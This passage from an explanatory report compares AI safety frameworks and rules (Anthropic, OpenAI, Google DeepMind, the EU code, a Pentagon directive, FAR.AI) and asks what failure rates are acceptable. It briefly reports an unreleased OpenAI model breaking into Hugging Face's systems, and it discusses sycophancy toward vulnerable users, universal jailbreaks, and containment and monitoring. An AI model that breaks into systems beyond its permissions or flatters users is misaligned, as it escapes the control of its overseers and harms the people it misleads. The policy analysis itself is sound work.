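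Earlier versions of the policy also committed the company to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, concludes that honesty about such constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow.

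OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. The company promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, the promise also covers development. An internal group recommends safeguards, and company leaders decide.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's 2025 version, says it is unclear whether the High threshold for biology means enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or 100% of them. It is also unclear how much assurance about the safeguards would be enough.

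OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. It can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with significantly stronger protections, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI can therefore release a model even at the highest capability level if it judges that the safeguards meet a higher standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

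The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels and requires a safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches one. A safety case is a written argument that the developer has reduced the risks to a manageable level. The framework does not specify what failure rate would count as manageable.

Capability thresholds are useful because a developer can test whether a model knows how to make a pathogen before anyone misuses it. A rate of catastrophes could be measured only after catastrophes had happened, which would be unacceptable. The weakness of capability thresholds is that they specify when safeguards are necessary but not how often the safeguards may fail.

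AI companies have sometimes paused their work, as weapons programs can. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety measures could keep up with development. Neither company said that a measured failure rate had crossed a limit set beforehand.

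### Rules from governments and outside groups

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to define risk tiers for their most advanced models. They must base the tiers on capabilities and may add other measures, including estimates of the risk itself. Before releasing a model, a company must decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. It may use a failure rate to do this, but the code doesn't require one or set an acceptable rate.

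EU law also uses scale directly, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A larger model therefore faces more duties even if it fails less often. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for legal requirements of this kind, depends on such compute thresholds, but the company's Preparedness Framework doesn't.

The Pentagon's main rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last reissued in 2023. It requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt, and designs that minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before use, and later changes to a system require further testing. The directive sets no maximum rate of unintended attacks. An individual program may still have a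 required mean time between failures for the vehicle or missile that carries the software.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards comes closer to a measured threshold. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it defines a set of popular jailbreak techniques, and ways of combining them, that any leading model should withstand. FAR.AI built it entirely from defenses that some developers already use, so a company that falls short can't say the problem is unsolvable. FAR.AI suggests governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. Passing doesn't certify that a model is secure, because the standard covers known attacks, not failures in use.

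| Rule | What it is based on | What a developer has to show | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds | A strong argument that catastrophe is not significantly more likely | None |
| OpenAI | High and Critical capability | Sufficiently minimized risk | None |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | A safety case | None |
| EU code of practice | Risk tiers, mainly capabilities | Acceptable risk, with a margin | Optional |
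| Pentagon directive | Autonomy in weapons | Minimized chance and consequences of unintended attacks | None in the directive |
| FAR.AI | Known jailbreak techniques | Resistance to those techniques | Measured under attack only |

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, along with how often the safeguards block harmless requests. It recommends doing this for each major way they offer a model, because the same model can have different protections on different platforms. The report also sketches "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker, which would serve roughly the same purpose for misuse as the integrity levels do for machinery.

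### Is it enough to beat the alternative?

On one view, a system is good enough once it fails less often than the people or technology it would replace. Waiting for something better keeps the worse alternative in use. In the RAND study *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, partly because the cars would keep improving. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to precisely zero, though the right choices can make them very small.

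The opposing view is that some failures must be removed or contained however rare they are. A severe failure can outweigh thousands of minor ones, and a lower average failure rate helps little if every copy of a system has the same flaw. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise's average crash rate didn't prevent California from suspending the company's driverless permits that month. The state said the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

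Containment can work with an imperfect model. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's and restricting its permissions like those of an untrusted computer account. The agent may still make a bad decision, but a separate program stops it from acting on that decision.

Comparing a chatbot's hallucination rate with the error rate of the existing alternative works well for many everyday uses. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay. Human staff also misstate fares, so passengers would be better off with the chatbot if it did so less often and its errors were no more harmful and easy to correct. But a chatbot that has a rule wrong may repeat the error to everyone who asks, while a clerk's mistake affects one caller, so the airline would need to compare the number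 of people misled as well as the error rate.

Some hallucinations are so easy to remove that there is little reason to tolerate them. A Deloitte Australia report for the government contained apparent AI errors, including references to works that don't exist. A program that looks up every reference could have caught those, whatever the model's hallucination rate, but it would not have caught wrong descriptions of real works. A single wrong drug dose can kill, so a hospital has good reason to take doses from a checked database even if the model is more accurate than its doctors.

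Sycophancy is harder to compare with a human baseline. Friends and paid advisers also tell people what they want to hear, but researchers have no accepted estimate of how often. OpenAI's reported cuts in sycophancy are large, but without a baseline they don't show whether the remaining rate is acceptable. An average can also hide a much higher rate among the people most at risk. A model that wrongly agrees with 1% of users overall might do better than a typical friend, yet still be dangerous if it wrongly agrees with 20% of users who are having delusions.

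Eliminating sycophancy is also a doubtful goal, since suppressing it can make a model reject valid corrections. For most conversations, a limit on the rate is probably the best available rule, provided that testers report the rate for vulnerable users separately. Severe cases need additional safeguards, such as having another copy of the model assess the facts without seeing the user's opinion, or referring conversations that show signs of a crisis to a person. Neither safeguard would work every time, so both are weaker than a program that blocks a payment.

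An average failure rate is least useful for jailbreaks, because attackers choose the inputs and reuse whatever works. The argument from alternatives still applies in another form. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival model, one more vulnerable model may add little danger. FAR.AI draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. An attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so everyone's safety depends heavily on the weakest model within reach. If each company excuses itself by pointing to a weaker rival, none has a reason to improve. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring approval from its board and an independent trust when such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

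The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a rule requiring their complete removal would ban every current model or, more likely, reward companies that didn't search thoroughly. Containment is a more realistic requirement for the most dangerous subjects. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of containment, with isolated test environments during research and blocking and monitoring after release. A simple limit on frequency is reasonable for jailbreaks that produce a rude poem, but not for those that unlock help with a pathogen. Anthropic has published an early draft of a severity scale that could help distinguish such cases.

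Containment can also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra's hacking abilities would block some work on fixing security flaws. Containment also depends on the developer learning about new jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that researchers who find one face inconsistent reporting channels, confidentiality agreements that suppress publication, and usage policies that forbid the testing itself.

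A developer can't patch or withdraw copies of an open model once people have downloaded them. The developer therefore has to set the deployment threshold on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards, and the model has to meet that threshold before release.
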